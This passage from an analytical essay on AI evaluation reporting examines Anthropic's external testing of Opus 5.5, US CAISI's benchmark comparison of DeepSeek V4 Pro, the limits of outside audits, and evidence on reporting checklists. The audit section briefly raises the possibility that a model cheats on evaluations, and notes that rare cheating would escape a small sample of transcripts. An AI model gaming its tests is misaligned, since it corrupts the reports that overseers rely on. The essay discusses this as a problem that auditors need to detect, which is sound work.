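Outside testing gives less support here than it may seem to. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. But METR (2026) examined a different risk, whether the model would speed up AI research at Anthropic. A reader would need to know what Frontier Design tested before counting its work as support.

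Anthropic deserves credit for including some unwelcome results in its summary. For example, in one set of tests without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. On weapons, the summary supports the claim that Anthropic found no large gain over Mythos 5.1. That comparison isn't enough to show that Opus 5.5 couldn't help someone develop a new weapon, because it's uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 could.

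### US CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro

US CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, in April and published the results on 1 May. Its main claim is that the model's capabilities are about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the best US models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

The setup is well documented. US CAISI ran the model on hardware it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check the installation. It reports which harness and token budgets it used for the agent tasks. It also chose its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

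US CAISI combined the results using a simple version of item response theory, a method from school testing. Like NIST's mixed models, it estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and Claude Opus 4.6 got 999, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), Opus should succeed about three times in four (odds of 3 to 1).

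The scores on individual benchmarks are less one-sided:

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | −17 |
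| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | +2 |

DeepSeek was slightly ahead in mathematics and about level in science. The eight-month gap comes from the other three domains, and its size depends on how much weight each domain gets. US CAISI weighted the five domains equally, so cyber and abstract reasoning, with one benchmark each, make up two fifths of the total. By a rough calculation, the average difference is 7.7 points if every domain counts equally and 4.8 if every benchmark does. US CAISI's weighting is reasonable and openly stated, but the gap matters little to a company that wants help with mathematics.

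DeepSeek's score of 800 has a 95% interval of 28 points either way, but the eight-month gap has none. Readers can estimate one from the scores. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, the best US model in the comparison, scored 1,260. If the frontier rose by 460 points in eight months, it gained nearly 60 a month, so 28 points are worth about half a month. Chance therefore matters much less than the choice of benchmarks, which accounts for most of the disagreement between the estimates of two months and eight.

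A careful reader would still have some questions for US CAISI. The chart behind the eight-month figure uses 16 benchmarks, but the report lists results for only nine. GPT-5, which DeepSeek supposedly matches, isn't in the table of scores. US CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks but didn't say how large the subset was. It had yet to publish the full description of PortBench, on which DeepSeek trailed by 16 points. It also updated the page on 2 May without noting what had changed.

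US CAISI slightly overstates its finding on cost. It writes that DeepSeek V4 costs less than "other models of similar capability", but it compared the model with only one, GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, but a customer also pays for failed attempts.

US CAISI is a US government body ranking a Chinese product against American ones, so readers may suspect bias. Its earlier evaluation, announced in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found DeepSeek's models behind on performance, cost and security. This time it reported that the Chinese model was usually cheaper, which a biased evaluator would have had reason to omit. Anyone with enough hardware can also download the model and repeat the public benchmarks, while nobody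 outside Anthropic can do this with Opus 5.5 in the form that Anthropic tests internally.

The report doesn't name a decision that the result should inform. The result supports the claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on US CAISI's chosen mix of tests as the best US model from eight months earlier. Nine benchmarks aren't enough to establish the much broader claim that China is eight months behind in AI.

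### What only private evidence can settle

Some questions remain open however carefully someone reads a report:

| Open question | What an auditor would need to see |
|---|---|
| Did the evaluators leave out any tests? | The log of every run, including abandoned ones |
| Did the grader mark the answers correctly, and did the model cheat? | The full transcripts |
| Had the model seen the questions? | The training data, or a search of it |
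| Was the tested model the one released? | Records of versions and later training |
| Did the developer set the threshold before it saw the results? | Dated internal documents |

An audit checks the records behind a claim, which most outside testing doesn't do. For example, METR ran five tasks on Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that gave it 10 business days of access through Anthropic's API. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses all this and says the work wasn't meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds. The tests therefore provide a second opinion on the model, but they don't audit Anthropic's records.

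A small audit can find common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If a grader has marked 5% of the answers wrongly, an auditor who reads 50 transcripts at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the model cheats in only one transcript in a thousand, the auditor has about a 5% chance of finding a case in 50 transcripts, and would need to search the full set with software first.

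An auditor can confirm that the evaluators did what they reported and left out nothing important. The auditor may not be able to tell from the developer's files whether a score on a virology test predicts what an attacker could do, which is a scientific question. The public also has to trust the auditor, so the same questions about who pays and who controls the text apply to the audit.

### Do checklists improve reports or only their appearance?

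Medicine has the longest experience with reporting checklists. CONSORT, first published in 1996, lists what researchers should include when they report a randomised trial. In a 2012 review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, Turner and colleagues examined 50 evaluations of the checklist's effect. Journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 measures, though the difference was statistically significant for only five. For example, 45% of trials in these journals adequately described how researchers hid the next patient's treatment group from the people enrolling patients, compared with 22% in other journals.

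This is encouraging, but better journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, and few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences. Even in endorsing journals, more than half the trials left out a basic detail.

In a randomised experiment, the journal *PLOS ONE* asked some researchers to fill in a checklist called ARRIVE when they submitted animal studies. Hair and colleagues reported in 2019 that no paper met the whole checklist, whether or not its authors had been asked to fill it in. The request improved only one item, on how the animals were housed and cared for. Asking people to complete a form seems to achieve little unless someone checks the answers.

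Both studies measured what researchers wrote down, so neither can show that checklists led to better experiments. Reuel and colleagues warn that AI companies may present a high completeness score as evidence of quality, so they give no grades or pass marks. They also argue that filling in forms by hand takes a lot of effort and that people haven't widely adopted this kind of documentation, which is why their software collects the information automatically. The software reduces the work but can't recover settings that nobody published.

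No trial like the one at *PLOS ONE* exists for AI reports. Dhar and colleagues admit that nobody has yet shown their cards to be useful. They suggest giving readers a short and a long version and testing whether those readers can find the conditions of a test, recognise an unsupported claim and work out how to challenge it. This would be a better test than counting completed fields, because a complete report can still mislead its readers.
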